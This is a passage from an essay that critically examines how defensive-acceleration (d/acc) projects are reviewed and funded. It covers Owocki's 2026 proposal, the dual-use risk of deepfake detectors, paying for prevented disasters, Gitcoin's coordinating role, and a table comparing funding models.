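In April, *The d/acc Ecosystem* (Owocki, 2026) proposed that each entry on the map state what attack it defends against and how. Reviewers would then ask whether the project will work, whether it will still be defensive if it succeeds, and whether it can support itself. Investors would fund the profitable projects, donors would fund public goods, and some projects would start with donations and become businesses later.

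His discussion of deepfakes shows how difficult the second test is. He calls software that detects them legitimately defensive, and the strongest form of defense because it uses AI to counter AI. But he also warns that someone could use a detector to make better deepfakes. A forger can run each fake past the detector, keep the changes that lower its score for fakeness, and repeat until the fake passes. This is easy if anyone can download the detector, so the openness favored in d/acc directly weakens the defense. A company can make its detector safer from forgers by keeping it secret, but then everyone else has to trust the company's judgment about what is real.

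A companion essay, Owocki's *d/acc Ecosystem* (2026), deals with measurement. If a defense prevents a disaster, nobody can be sure the disaster would have happened without it. Owocki suggests paying projects for results they have already achieved, where possible. This suits an encryption tool with millions of users much better than a network of virus sensors. If the chance of a serious pandemic is 2% each year, there is a 67% chance of having none in 20 years, and the network's builders would have to wait that long to be paid.

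Owocki wants the Ethereum community to be the main funder, because d/acc's success would make Ethereum more valuable. He also wants one organization, presumably Gitcoin, to vet projects, bring funders together and become the "central coordination point" for the field. But he warns in the same essay that a defense with a single funder is fragile. Gitcoin would also be judging a field that includes its own funding system, which appears on the map. Several competing reviewers with public criteria would be slower, but they would fit d/acc's preference for decentralization.

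A smaller project, the d/acc research group, discusses the ideas behind d/acc and leaves building technology to others. Its *Introduction* proposes a "critical d/acc" that keeps all four meanings of the "d" and examines each one in a discussion open to anyone. The group assumes that the ideas behind d/acc are "antifragile", so criticism will make them stronger. It is odd to assume this before the criticism starts. If members found that defense and decentralization conflict in most of the important cases, they might have to conclude that the program should give one of them up.

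| Variant | Who pays | Who controls the result | What counts as defense |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buterin's Balvi | Buterin, from his cryptocurrency windfall | Anyone, because the work is open source | Detecting, preventing and treating airborne disease |
| EF's def/acc | EF and later investors, with cloud credits from Microsoft | Founders and shareholders | Protection from pandemics, cybercrime, powerful AI and war, including missile defense |
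| BlueDot's hackathons | Halcyon Futures and other sponsors | The teams, and AI companies that adopt their tools | Biological and digital security, and also control of AI itself |
| Military companies | Investors, then governments as customers | Governments, within whatever limits their laws set | Anything that protects or deters, including strike drones and missiles |
| Foresight and resilience work | Donors and research funders | Grant recipients and the institutions that take the advice | Security research, and ways for society to avoid, withstand or repair harm |
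| d/acc days and pop-up communities | Sponsors and participants | Each project's own team, often with open designs | Security, health and shared decisions, along with tools that improve life |
| Gitcoin's proposal | Mainly the Ethereum community, with investors and donors | Each project, with one organization vetting the field | Whatever passes a review of its likely effect on attackers and defenders |
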